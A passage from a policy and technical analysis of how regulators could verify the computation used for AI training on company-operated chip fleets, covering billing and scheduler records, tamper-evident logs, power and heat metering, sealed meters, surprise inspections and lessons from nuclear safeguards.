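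Quota is a poor measure of use, because many teams buy more than they need as insurance against shortages. Even the hardware a job holds can differ from what it uses. In a representative group of machines, high-priority jobs held about 70% of processor capacity but accounted for about 60% of processor use. They held 55% of memory but accounted for 85% of memory use.

Telemetry, the stream of readings that machines send to monitoring software, comes closer to measuring computation. Google Cloud's *Monitor TPU VMs* lists counts of chips allocated to a healthy machine, chips that are active and chips in poor health. It also lists duty cycle, the percentage of time that a chip spends processing anything, and TensorCore utilization, the operations that the chip's matrix units perform as a percentage of the most they could perform. A chip that works constantly but inefficiently can have a duty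 cycle of 100% and a low TensorCore utilization.

According to Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library*, the software samples TensorCore utilization for 10 microseconds every second. Over thirty days, it observes each chip for 26 seconds. The average over thousands of chips should still be accurate, unless the samples keep landing at the same point in a repeating pattern of work.

| Record | What it measures | What it leaves out |
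|---|---|---|
| Customer bill | Hours a customer had the chip | Whether the chip did any work |
| Internal quota | The most a team may request | What the team used |
| Scheduler log | Which job and team held which machines, and when | Whether the job's name describes the work |
| Inventory and repair records | Which chips exist and which are out of service | Chips that nobody entered |
| Duty cycle | Share of time spent processing | How much arithmetic the chip did |
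| TensorCore utilization | Operations as a share of the maximum | Which model the operations served |

Google also combines such records into a measure of how productively its fleet works. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, define it for the TPUs that Google uses internally as a product of three shares:

productivity = scheduling × runtime × program

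The scheduling share is the time during which jobs had all the chips they needed, divided by the fleet's total chip-time. The runtime share is the fraction of that time in which jobs made progress they later saved. The program share is the time the work would have taken at the chips' peak speed, divided by the time it took.

Because the program share starts from the number of operations a model needs, a verifier could use the same figures to estimate total computation:

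operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × productivity

For the example campus, shares of 92%, 90% and 48% would multiply to about 40%, the utilization assumed so far. At that rate, the campus would perform roughly 10^26 operations in thirty days.

This total can be lower than the number of operations the hardware performed. The runtime share leaves out work lost when a job crashes, and the program share starts from the model's program before the compiler changes it. Repeated calculations can make the difference large. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations in a training run that the operator declares as 10^25. A verifier therefore has to specify which total it wants before comparing records.

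It also has to specify how long the operator must keep them. NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Observability*, a reference design for AI data centers, keeps readings for one to two weeks in fast storage and for months to years in a cheaper archive. Software filters and samples the data before storing it. A verifier investigating a year-long training run could find that the operator had deleted the detailed readings from the run's first months, or had never stored them.

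### Cloud companies as record keepers

Heim and colleagues propose two jobs for cloud companies. As record keepers, they would store information about customers and usage and give it to a regulator when the law required. As verifiers, they would compare what a customer had declared with what its hardware did. For example, a developer might say it had trained several small models instead of one large one. The cloud company would check this claim against its own data and contact the regulator if the two didn't match.

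Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate how much computation a customer used. The theoretical method needs only billing data. It multiplies the number of chips rented by their peak speed, the rental time and an assumed utilization. The empirical method uses measurements such as chip counter readings, memory traffic or power draw.

The theoretical method is crude, but it can clear many customers without further investigation. Suppose customers rent 30 million accelerator-hours on the example campus in a month. At 40% utilization, that is enough for 4.3 × 10^25 operations. A single customer renting all of it could have passed the EU threshold. If ten customers rented equal shares, each could have performed only 4.3 × 10^24 operations, so none could have reached the threshold that month without other hardware.

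A developer can divide a run among several cloud companies, so Heim and colleagues want each company to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer that rents enough chips to reach a threshold within a few months deserves attention even if it moves to another company after a few weeks.

They rate billing data as very difficult or impossible for customers to alter, because the cloud company produces it. On rented hardware, customers can more easily manipulate some of the more detailed evidence, such as telemetry. Google's collector for TPU readings runs inside the customer's virtual machine, and Google Cloud explains how to change its collection frequency or replace its settings.

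### When the customer is a colleague

The safeguards that stop a customer from tampering with a cloud bill don't work when the cloud company is also the user. Internal charges have no matching invoice outside the firm, and Google chooses the job names, their categories and the hourly price.

Internal prices are especially hard to interpret, because a verifier who knew only how much a team had paid could not calculate how many hours it had used. Verma and colleagues report that the price of quota reflects Google's capacity planning and varies between data centers. At the lowest priority, every user has unlimited quota, although jobs there may wait indefinitely for a free machine.

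Wongpanich and colleagues already divide Google's internal work into training, real-time serving of users and bulk inference, as well as by product area, type of model and number of chips. Google uses this breakdown to decide what hardware to install and which software to improve, so it has a business reason to keep it accurate.

The best argument for trusting internal records is probably that the firm itself relies on them. A research team has reason to complain if the firm charges it for hours it didn't receive, and engineers need accurate logs to diagnose failures. To deceive a verifier on a large scale, an operator would have to falsify records it relied on or keep a second set. Either would involve more people, any of whom might report it.

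But all of those people work for the same firm. Heim and colleagues conclude that a cloud company and an AI developer have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting when they are the same company or close partners, because both gain from rapid progress. They recommend more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, rules to keep the two businesses sufficiently independent.

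One advantage of a self-operated fleet is that the firm is responsible for any violation, because it is both the customer and the cloud company. On a rented cloud, a verifier that finds a violation may not know which of the two to blame, a problem that Baker and colleagues would address with reporting duties.

### Reconciling a month on the example campus

A verifier can test records by checking that they add up. Suppose the operator accounts for the example campus's 72 million accelerator-hours in thirty days like this:

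| Use | Accelerator-hours | Main record | Who or what could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billed to customers | 30 million | Invoices | Customers |
| Internal work | 36 million | Scheduler logs and internal charges | No outside party |
| Idle or under repair | 6 million | Health readings and repair records | Power meters and inspectors |
| Total | 72 million | Inventory × 720 hours | A count of the chips |

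The most obvious error this exposes is missing time. If the scheduler logs contained only 33 million hours of internal work, 3 million hours would be unaccounted for. That equals about 4,200 accelerators running all month, enough for 4.3 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilization. If the entries totaled more than 72 million hours, the operator would have counted some hours twice.

Power readings make the check stronger. The 6 million idle hours correspond to an average of 8,333 idle accelerators. If a busy accelerator draws 1 kW and an idle one draws 0.2 kW, the campus's average IT load should be 91.7 MW for the busy chips plus 1.7 MW for the idle ones, or about 93 MW. A reading of 100 MW would leave nearly 7 MW unexplained, more than three times the meter error of 2 MW assumed earlier.

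This doesn't prove that the chips recorded as idle were working, because the busy ones may have drawn more power than expected. Reading the power meters on some of the racks that the operator recorded as idle would be more reliable. Repair records allow a similar test. A machine that was out of service for two weeks should have drawn little power, and Google's health readings include the machine's identity, so a verifier could look for a matching fault.

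Adding up hours cannot reveal chips missing from the inventory, so inspectors would have to count the hardware. If the operator left out 1,000 accelerators, the total would fall to 71.28 million hours, and the rest of the records could still match it.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how inspectors could compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the owner's records. They also describe a 2026 U.S. indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of helping to smuggle chips to China and of showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels. Comparing serial numbers is therefore not enough, and inspectors should also check that the machines work.

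Customers' invoices also leave a gap, because they show what a customer paid for, which can include capacity it reserved but never used. Google's monitoring distinguishes chips a customer has purchased from chips allocated to a running machine. Borg lets low-priority jobs use resources that others leave free, and if an operator did the same with rented accelerators, some of the 30 million billed hours could include internal work. The invoices would still match, so the verifier would need the customers' own activity readings to find the difference between billed and used hours.

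### Five million hours under the wrong label

The totals are no help at all if the operator assigns real hours to the wrong kind of work. Suppose that 20 million of the 36 million internal hours were training and 16 million were inference, but the operator moved 5 million from one category to the other:

| Use | True hours | Reported hours |
|---|---|---|
| Billed to customers | 30 million | 30 million |
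| Internal training | 20 million | 15 million |
| Internal inference | 16 million | 21 million |
| Idle or under repair | 6 million | 6 million |
| Total | 72 million | 72 million |

The chips exist, were busy, and drew about as much power as a verifier would expect. At 40% utilization, 5 million chip-hours are enough for 7.2 × 10^24 operations, or 72% of the EU threshold. Doing the same for two months could therefore hide a run that exceeded the threshold.

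The verifier has to look at individual jobs to find the error. The number of chips in a job is one clue. Wongpanich and colleagues report that very large jobs took up a growing share of Google's internal fleet over a year. A job that holds thousands of linked TPUs for weeks would look odd if it were labeled routine inference, though some inference also runs on many chips.

The program itself is a better clue. Google Cloud documents a diagnostic tool that reports a fingerprint of the program running on each TPU core, along with a number for that run. If Google stored these readings, a verifier could search for jobs with the same fingerprint but different labels. The verifier could also ask to see the program and re-run part of it. But a small change to the program would probably change its fingerprint, so different fingerprints wouldn't show that two jobs were unrelated.

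Scheduler logs also list jobs rather than training runs. A run that crashes and restarts may appear as several jobs, and in the system that Verma and colleagues describe, a job can't extend beyond one group of machines. To calculate the size of a run, the verifier would have to know which entries belonged together, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the operator.

The records don't establish what kind of work the chips did, but they list every claim, so the verifier could check a random sample of the labels instead of all of them. In the table, 5 million of the 21 million hours reported as inference, or about 24%, were really training. By the same formula as for probes on boards, a random sample of eleven reported inference hours would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. For each sampled hour, the operator would have to produce the model, requests and answers so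 that the verifier could re-run them. A classifier based on telemetry or a current probe could provide further evidence if it had been recording at the time.

### Making later changes visible

Sampling works only if the operator can't rewrite an entry after learning that the verifier has chosen it. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by using hashes, the short fingerprints of data that Cankaya and colleagues use for network traffic.

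Each entry in the log has a hash that depends on the entry and on the previous hash:

h_n = H(entry_n, h_(n−1))

H is a public function for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. Suppose the operator sends the latest hash to the verifier every hour. If the operator later changes entry 500, h_500 changes too, and so does every hash after it. When the verifier receives the entries and recalculates the chain, the result no longer matches the hashes it holds. Deleting or inserting an entry has the same effect.

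The cost is tiny. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so hourly hashes for a month come to about 23 KB. They reveal nothing useful about the jobs, so the operator can keep the log confidential until the verifier asks for particular entries. (A variant that arranges the hashes in a tree lets the operator prove that one entry belongs to the log without handing over all the others.)

Honest operators also need to correct mistakes. Google Cloud lists several kinds of billing adjustment, including one for usage that it reported incorrectly and one that changes an item's description without changing its cost. Reconciling totals would miss the second kind. A tamper-evident log keeps the original entry and adds the correction after it, so a verifier could see how many hours the operator had moved from one category to another and ask why.

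Google Cloud's *Structure of FOCUS data export* uses the word "immutable" for a billing dataset that Google provides to customers. That presumably means the customer can't edit it. Google supplies the data, so the label doesn't guarantee that Google can't change it. For a firm's internal log, someone outside the firm has to hold the hashes so that changes by the firm can be detected.

Even then, the chain proves only that an entry hasn't changed since the operator wrote it. If the scheduler recorded a training job as inference from the start, the false entry would still have a valid hash. A job the operator never recorded would leave no broken link, although its hours might be missing from the reconciliation.

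The log still makes cheating harder because the operator has to commit to any false entries before it knows which hours the verifier will check. Each entry could also include hashes of the job's program, inputs and results, so the operator couldn't replace them with more convincing ones later.

Verma and colleagues describe a Borg simulator that loads saved scheduler states and lets engineers step through past changes. If the simulator still exists in some form, a verifier could use it to check whether the recorded decisions followed from the recorded requests. A made-up history would also have to pass that test, but the verifier would be running Google's software on Google's data.

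The traffic recorder proposed by Cankaya and colleagues avoids entries that are false from the start, because the operator doesn't write the record. A scheduler log lacks this safeguard because only the operator's software assigns the jobs.

### What auditors already check

Large companies already let outside auditors examine some of these records. A financial audit tests a company's accounts for errors large enough to mislead investors. For a cloud business, auditors may compare a sample of invoices with contracts, usage data and payments, and check that the servers on the balance sheet exist. These checks give a verifier some evidence that the inventory and the figure of 30 million billed hours are accurate.

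A financial audit gives much less assurance about the 36 million internal hours. When one part of a company charges another, the charges cancel out in the group's accounts. They can affect each division's reported profit, so auditors may look at how the company divides shared costs, but they have little reason to check whether a particular job was training.

Relabelling could have only a small effect on the accounts, by moving costs between research spending, where companies generally put training, and cost of sales, where they put inference for paying users. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* lists one recent TPU at $1.35 an hour and another at $2.10, so 5 million hours are worth $6.75 million to $10.5 million. A common rule of thumb treats an error as significant at about 5% of pre-tax profit, which is $5 billion for a company that earns $100 billion. An auditor could miss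 the relabelled hours, and hundreds of similar errors, and still be right to approve that company's accounts.

For a controls report, an auditor examines a company's procedures instead of its account balances. In the United States, these are usually SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports. SOC 1 covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting, such as those over billing. SOC 2 covers security and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether systems process data accurately. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report adds tests of whether they worked over a period, often six months to a year.

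A Type 2 report might show that only authorized staff could change usage records and that the system logged every change. This is useful evidence that a rogue employee did not falsify the records, but much weaker evidence that management did not, because management chooses what the report covers and can authorize changes. An auditor could also confirm that every job had a label without checking whether the labels were accurate.

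The closest proposal to an audit of computation is Avellar and Grunewald's compute provisioning audit, which examines how much capacity a cloud company has provided to its customers. They rate its likely effectiveness as medium and its intrusiveness as fairly high, and they classify it as new because nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. They aim to find customers who use chips for prohibited purposes, so a version for internal work would have to be broadened to cover every job on the fleet, set a tolerance in accelerator-hours instead of dollars, and re-execute a sample. The next section discusses who should appoint the auditor.

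### Records compared with a meter in the chip

On-chip metering could support the same kind of reconciliation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that secure hardware produce a receipt for every workload, similar to the certificates Baker and colleagues outline. A developer could then show that none of its receipts belonged to a forbidden training run and that together they accounted for the full capacity of its data centers. The receipts could stay confidential because the developer would prove only those two claims.

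The arithmetic is the same as for the 72 million hours, but a receipt would record much more about the computation than a scheduler log does, and software outside the secure hardware couldn't forge one.

The operator's records already exist, and they cover old chips as well as new ones without the verifier having to replace any hardware. One row per accelerator-hour on the example campus would come to 72 million rows a month, or about 14 GB at 200 bytes each, which an ordinary computer can search. The records also show who requested each job, which budget paid for it and what the team said it was for. A chip can't measure these facts, so an investigator would want the records even if every chip had a perfect meter.

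The difference in trust between the two kinds of record is also smaller on a self-operated fleet, because the operator would hold the keys that sign the receipts. If the company itself decided to cheat, the verifier would need independent evidence to check either kind of record, such as a power reading from its own meter or a job it had re-run.

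## Who installs the meters and checks the records

A company normally chooses and pays the auditor that checks its accounts. Investors accept this partly because they have other ways to judge the company. The verifier of a self-operated fleet may have few other ways to judge the operator, so it should probably appoint the auditors and inspectors itself, perhaps funded by a fee on all operators. Similar questions arise about who owns the meters, who seals them and who supplies the chips for re-execution.

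Nuclear inspection is the closest precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check what states declare about their nuclear material, a system called safeguards. According to the IAEA, a core group of about 275 inspectors covers more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. An arrangement for data centers could borrow much of the procedure, but the operator would keep some control at every step:

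| Step | What the operator still controls |
|---|---|
| 1. Agree the list of sites | What it declares, and where it puts new chips |
| 2. Map power and network entry points | The drawings, and later building work |
| 3. Install and seal the meters | The rooms, and usually the electricians |
| 4. Witness reference recordings | Which jobs run at the time |
| 5. Collect the data | Physical access to the devices |
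| 6. Reconcile the sources | The logs, bills and job labels |
| 7. Investigate anomalies | The explanations it offers |
| 8. Visit without notice | How quickly inspectors get through the gate |

### Finding every way into a site

The list of sites has to cover every building where the operator owns or uses accelerators, including leased halls, and give the floor plans and the number and model of chips for each. The verifier can check the list against satellite images, utility records and chip shipments. To keep the list current, the rules could require the operator to report new hardware before switching it on.

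Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a nuclear practice called design information verification, in which inspectors visit a plant during construction to check that it has no hidden rooms or pipes. Tracing a cable is much easier before the builders cover it, so new campuses are a good place to start.

At an existing site, inspectors would have to walk the site and map everything that carries power, heat or data across the boundary, such as grid connections, generators, gas pipes, cooling loops and fiber. Baker and colleagues mention hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. The operator's drawings and the contractors' invoices would help. The verifier could then seal unused entry points and aim cameras at the rest. It would need its own cameras, in tamper-evident housings, because the operator controls the recordings from the data center's existing security cameras.

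### Whose meter and whose seal

The cheapest option is to read the meters already on the operator's switchboards, but it takes a lot of work to trust them. Under IAEA guidance on sharing equipment with a facility, a senior official has to approve each arrangement, and specialists have to analyze how someone could defeat the equipment in that particular use. The equipment stays under the agency's seal or a common seal. The guidance also recommends involving the agency during the facility's design.

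The operator and the verifier could share a power meter by using one current sensor with two outputs, one for the operator's control room and one for a recorder that the verifier owns. The seal would have to cover the sensor and wiring as well as the recorder. The verifier can more easily trust a separate meter of its own, but the operator may worry that this meter contains something harmful. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, published designs that both sides can inspect. They would also keep the devices off the internet, which prevents leaks and stops anyone from sending a sabotage command to all of them at once.

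The seals can be simple. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* describes a single-use metal seal with unique markings on the inside, which the agency records in advance. Inspectors later send the seal back, and agency staff check the markings for signs of tampering. Inspectors can check a fiber-optic type, called COBRA, without removing it.

An article from the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, criticizes the IAEA for adopting seals designed for domestic security with little change. Domestic seals mainly protect the owner from thieves and dishonest staff, but treaty seals have to work against the owner, who has plenty of time and skilled engineers. Seals at a self-operated fleet would also have to work against the owner, so the locks and tamper labels that data centers use against intruders may not be good enough.

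Sealing every meter would also take a lot of work. At Meta's limit of 197.5 kW per row panel, the example campus needs at least 507 panels. One seal per panel would equal nearly 2% of the 27,900 seals the IAEA verified worldwide in 2021. Covering all 15.7 GW on Epoch AI's map would take about 80,000 seals. A verifier might therefore meter the main supply everywhere and use panel meters only in halls where the operator runs its own work.

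### From recordings to a comparison

Inspectors next witness the reference recordings. Undeclared training during a recording can ruin the reference, so inspectors should choose the racks and the time themselves and disconnect other equipment. During the same visit, they can replace some of the operator's figures with their own. For example, they could measure the power per accelerator by running a few racks idle and then at full load.

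After that, the meters should record continuously. Baker and colleagues also consider measuring at regular intervals, often enough that the operator couldn't practically reduce its activity just before each measurement, or at random times, often enough to keep the margin of error small. The amount of data is small, since 507 panel meters each taking ten four-byte readings a second would produce less than 2 GB a day. The verifier should treat any gap in the data as an anomaly, even if the cause turns out to be an ordinary power cut.

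The verifier can then compare sources that have different weaknesses:

| Compare | With | A mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity entering the site | Heat leaving it | An unmetered supply or a faulty sensor |
| Electricity entering the site | Panel readings plus cooling and losses | Equipment outside the declared halls |
| Idle hours in the scheduler log | Power drawn by those racks | Chips were working while the log listed them as idle |
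| Chips in the inventory | Factory shipments and repair records | Missing or moved chips |
| Declared public service | Data sent to users | The chips were doing something else |

An operator hiding 5,000 accelerators would have to make the electricity, heat and inventory figures agree, even though different instruments and people produce them. Training jobs labelled as other work would still pass most of these comparisons, so the verifier also has to re-run a sample of jobs.

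### Five megawatts too many

Suppose the supply meters on the example campus read 110 MW, which implies an IT load of 100 MW at a PUE of 1.10, but the cooling water carries away 105 MW of heat. The extra 5 MW could come from 5,000 undeclared accelerators. At the usual 40% utilization, they would perform 5.2 × 10^24 operations in thirty days and pass the EU threshold within two months.

The excess could also be measurement error. Suppose the typical errors are 2 MW for the electricity meter, 2 MW for the temperature measurement and 1 MW for the flow meter. If they are independent, the combined error is √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3 MW, and a compliant site would show an excess of 5 MW or more about 5% of the time. A verifier that made twenty such comparisons a month should expect about one excess of that size by chance. The first checks therefore need to be quick and cheap.

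| Possible explanation | Next measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty thermometer | Swap the inlet and outlet thermometers | The temperature rise changes from 10.5 K to 9.5 K |
| Faulty flow meter | Clamp a second one to the pipe | It reads about 5% lower |
| Faulty electricity meter | Put a second one on the same feed | It reads about 5% higher |
| Heat from battery rooms or another tenant | Measure those branches of the loop | They account for the 5 MW |
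| Stored energy | Extend the comparison to a week | The excess disappears |
| A declared generator missing from the total | Read its output and fuel meters | It supplied the missing power |
| An undeclared supply | Compare heat and panel readings hall by hall | A hall gives off more heat than its panels supply |

Swapping the inlet and outlet thermometers is a particularly good test because it needs no new equipment. If the outlet thermometer reads 0.5 K too high, a true rise of 10 K appears as 10.5 K before the swap and 9.5 K after it. If the true rise is 10.5 K and both thermometers are accurate, the reading stays at 10.5 K.

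Battery rooms are a likely innocent cause. The uninterruptible power supplies lose 2–4% of the power that passes through them, or 2–4 MW here. If the same water cools those rooms, it also carries heat that the PUE calculation excludes from the IT load.

The verifier can quickly rule out heat stored in the water as a source of 5 MW for a full day. The campus's 1,000 cubic meters of water release about 4.2 GJ for each degree they cool. Supplying 5 MW for an hour takes 18 GJ, which would cool the water by 4.3 K. Supplying it for a day would cool the water by more than 100 K, which is impossible. A 120 MWh battery could deliver 5 MW for a day, but it would then have to recharge, and the supply meter would record that.

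If the excess remains, the verifier should try to locate it. Suppose the campus has 20 halls that each normally give off 5 MW, and the excess is 5 MW. If all the extra heat came from one hall, that hall's output would double, which even a poor sensor could detect. If every hall's reading were 5% too high, a shared calibration error would be more likely, although undeclared equipment spread evenly across the halls would produce the same readings.

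Finding an undeclared supply still wouldn't show that anyone had trained a model. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier first asks for clarification, ideally through a standing commission of experts like those that arms-control agreements have used. The verifier can then inspect the suspicious area more intensively or ask for more detailed information. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its accelerators during the investigation.

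Locating the problem also makes a shutdown much cheaper. Shutting down the whole campus for a day would lose 2.4 million accelerator-hours, worth $3.2–5.0 million at Google's list prices of $1.35–2.10 an hour for two recent TPUs. Shutting down one hall would cost a twentieth as much.

### Visits without notice

Surprise visits help because an operator can't prepare a site for a visit it doesn't expect. Suppose visits come at random, at an average rate of one a month. The chance that at least one falls within a period of t months is:

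chance = 1 − e^(−t)

This gives 95% for a 90-day training run and 62% for the 29-day run that occupies the whole example campus. If the visits came on the first of every month instead, the operator would know after each one that no other would come for several weeks.

Surprise visits are much better for checking hardware than for catching a particular job, because an operator can stop a job in seconds but can't easily remove 5,000 accelerators while inspectors wait at the gate. The sealed meters should have recorded the job.

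Inspectors may need to visit several sites on the same day. The IAEA lists borrowing material from another facility during an inspection as a known way to conceal a diversion, and a firm could hide a shortage of chips in the same way. Counting the chips at those sites simultaneously and checking their serial numbers would expose the shortage. The rules also need a time limit for admitting inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that a regime can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

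### Chips that the operator supplied

Re-running declared work greatly reduces how much computation an operator could hide despite energy metering, but the verifier needs chips like the operator's. NVIDIA's chips are available from many sellers, but Google is ultimately the only source of TPUs, so a verifier that simply ordered some would be relying on the firm under inspection for its test equipment.

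One solution is to draw chips at random from the fleet. The operator declares its inventory, and the verifier then picks racks and removes them the same day. The operator can't give those racks special treatment unless it has prepared the entire fleet. The verifier should choose racks that are in use, since the operator could more easily prepare a small store of spares.

A verifier could also buy or borrow a rack of TPUs from a customer that runs them in its own data center, without Google knowing which rack. This works only for TPU models that Google sells, and Google might keep its newest design for itself or run different firmware on its own chips. Renting TPUs on Google Cloud would be easier, but they would still be in Google's buildings and under its control.

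Supervised use on site is the least disruptive option. The verifier chooses a few racks, disconnects them from the network, attaches its own power meter and runs the test while the operator's staff watch. The chips and secrets stay in the building, but the verifier has to rely on the operator's premises and probably its firmware.

The verifier could compare racks from more than one source. If a rack from a customer and a rack from the fleet ran the same program but used noticeably different amounts of energy, the operator would have to explain why. For scale, separate A100s agreed to within 2–3% in the tests behind the energy bound.

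None of these methods makes the design itself independent. Baker and colleagues warn that a hidden function could make a chip behave differently during a test, and every TPU of that model could contain it. For example, if the chip ran slower during tests, declared work would seem to need more hours than it really did. They suggest three checks:

- The operator converts its code to run on hardware that the verifier trusts.
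- The verifier models how much energy the chip should use and compares this with measurements.
- The verifier emulates the chip in software, at roughly 10,000 times the normal cost, so this is practical only for tiny samples.

The verifier can also surround the operator's accelerators with processors and network equipment from its own suppliers.

Baker and colleagues report that TPUs have long produced repeatable results and that Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure. This is an advantage because a second TPU could reproduce a result exactly, leaving the operator no rounding differences to exploit. But if both chips had the same hidden function, they could produce the same wrong answer. A different kind of hardware would provide a more independent check, though its results would usually match only approximately.

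A verifier would need only about 100 accelerators, or two racks of 64, to re-run 0.1% of the example campus's declared work as fast as the campus performs it. A training step that took 10,000 accelerators ten seconds would take those two racks about 13 minutes, if the model fitted in their memory.

The harder task is creating a place where both sides trust the equipment. In the trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues propose, the verifier supplies and guards the machines, while the operator controls what information leaves. The operator might search people as they leave and block radio signals from the room. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order", but argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

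### What nuclear accounting can and can't teach

Safeguards depend heavily on material accounting. For each period, inspectors calculate:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

This works well for chips because inspectors can count them. If the example campus starts a month with 100,000 accelerators, receives 2,000 and sends away 1,500, it should finish with 100,500. If inspectors count only 100,380, then 120 accelerators, or nearly two racks, are unaccounted for.

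Computation is more like the liquids and powders in a nuclear plant, which inspectors have to measure instead of count. The IAEA judges missing material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. According to the IAEA, the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan has a capacity of 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a significant quantity is 0.1% of annual output. A measurement error of 1% would be 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

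The example campus has a similar problem, because a year-long run at the EU threshold uses only 0.8% of the campus's capacity. At Rokkasho, the solution was to add continuous monitoring. More than 20 systems, with hundreds of radiation detectors, send readings in real time to an inspection center at the plant. This is a good model for a large AI campus, where inspectors could have a permanent office and read the meters without sending raw data off site.

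Nuclear safeguards also show the danger of watching only declared sites. In the 1990s, after nuclear activities were discovered at undeclared locations in some states, the International Atomic Energy Agency began a program to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors access beyond the usual facilities.

The comparison with nuclear inspections fails in part because past power draw cannot be measured again. Inspectors who doubt a nuclear material balance can remeasure the stock, which Baker and colleagues describe as a common but slow and costly response. If a power meter missed last month's draw, the verifier has only the operator's records, with no equivalent of the environmental samples that can reveal past nuclear work.

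Inspectors may also have less time than nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA estimates that it takes 3–12 months to turn low-enriched uranium into finished metal components for a weapon, though only 7–10 days if a state starts with plutonium metal. A trained model is ready to use as soon as the run ends, and the operator can copy it. Eight kilograms of plutonium will remain dangerous, but improving algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability, so a computation threshold that makes sense today could soon be too high.

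In one way, a company is easier to inspect than a state, because a national regulator could make access a legal condition of running a large data center. The company then couldn't end inspections and keep operating. Iran, by contrast, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace, and inspectors lost the access it provided.

### What current rules would supply

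Governments are starting to collect data-center figures, but mostly for energy planning. On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that it would cover data centers with at least 1 MW of IT capacity and have about 1,400 respondents. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA (2026) described plans for a mandatory survey, but the November notice doesn't specify whether companies would have to answer.

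In its pilot surveys, the EIA asked about annual electricity use, on-site generation and PUE. These figures are useful for checking capacity, but an annual total is too coarse for almost everything else. The example campus uses about 964 GWh a year. An undeclared 5 MW load running for 90 days would add 10.8 GWh, or 1.1%, which is less than the 2% meter error assumed earlier. Reconciling accelerator-hours works best with hourly data, and the training detector requires at least two readings a second, or 63 million a year.

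The EIA would publish only combined figures, under a 2018 law that protects statistical data. That law also generally prevents agencies from using a company's answers for enforcement, so an AI regulator probably couldn't get the figures for one campus. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for mandatory reporting with a more detailed breakdown. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office asked in a 2026 letter for hourly and peak consumption as well as annual totals. Hourly figures would show when a campus was busy but not the faster changes in power use during training.

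Another US measure could help with the list of sites. Federal energy regulators have approved a proposal for utilities to report customers with at least 50 MW of demand to a large-load registry, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The registry would include the example campus but not a 5 MW site with 5,000 chips.

EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 requires data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power to report annually on measures including total energy, energy used by IT equipment, water use and data traffic. An authority that received all of these figures could compare them for a single site, but the public sees only combined results. The figures come from the operators themselves and have the same timing problem as the American survey.

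The EU's AI Act deals with training more directly. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that they will meet it. Their documentation must state how much computation, training time and energy a model used. If they don't know the energy figure, they may estimate it from the computation, but then it can't serve as an independent check on the computation they report.

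Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, and request access to the model's source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine its developer. The articles on general-purpose models don't mention entering data centers or installing meters, so the Commission might need the operator's agreement or a new law to carry out the procedure described here.

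In the United States, the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December 2026, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. With the right training and access, they could witness reference recordings and check whether the jobs running match the jobs in the scheduler log.

### Cost, secrecy and security

Forms cost far less than inspections. The EIA estimates that its survey costs $1.16 million a year in total, or about $830 and 8.7 hours per response. The IAEA (2015) had €131 million in its regular budget for safeguards in 2014, plus €31.8 million in other contributions.

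Even so, the cost looks small beside the cost of AI hardware. If each of the example campus's 507 panel meters cost $5,000 to buy and install, which is only a guess, the total would be $2.5 million. The accelerators would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each. If installation stopped every accelerator for four hours, the operator would also lose 400,000 accelerator-hours, worth $540,000–840,000 at the TPU prices above. Clamp-on sensors could avoid most of that loss.

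Trade secrets are a more serious objection. Energy Central, summarizing a report by *Wired* in April, notes that companies still treat most data-center energy figures as proprietary. A competitor could use a detailed power record to work out when a firm was training, how efficiently its chips worked and perhaps when it planned to release a model.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that the verifier doesn't have to publish or even receive most of this information. Baker and colleagues describe tests that reveal only whether the operator passed. That result is one bit, while the parameters of a large model take up terabytes. Outputs of intermediate size are the difficult cases, because a few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm. Pass-or-fail results would also make honest mistakes harder to sort out, so the operator may sometimes prefer to show more.

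Checking the records could expose users' data as well as the operator's secrets, because re-running a sample of inference requires users' prompts. A self-operated fleet may serve millions of users, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they won't keep any data. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping records for only a few days, letting large customers store their own, or exempting small ones. They estimate that storage adds only about 0.01% to the cost of inference, so the main obstacle is privacy. Exemptions would make the accounting less precise, because small customers might not notice if the operator used a smaller model than it claimed.

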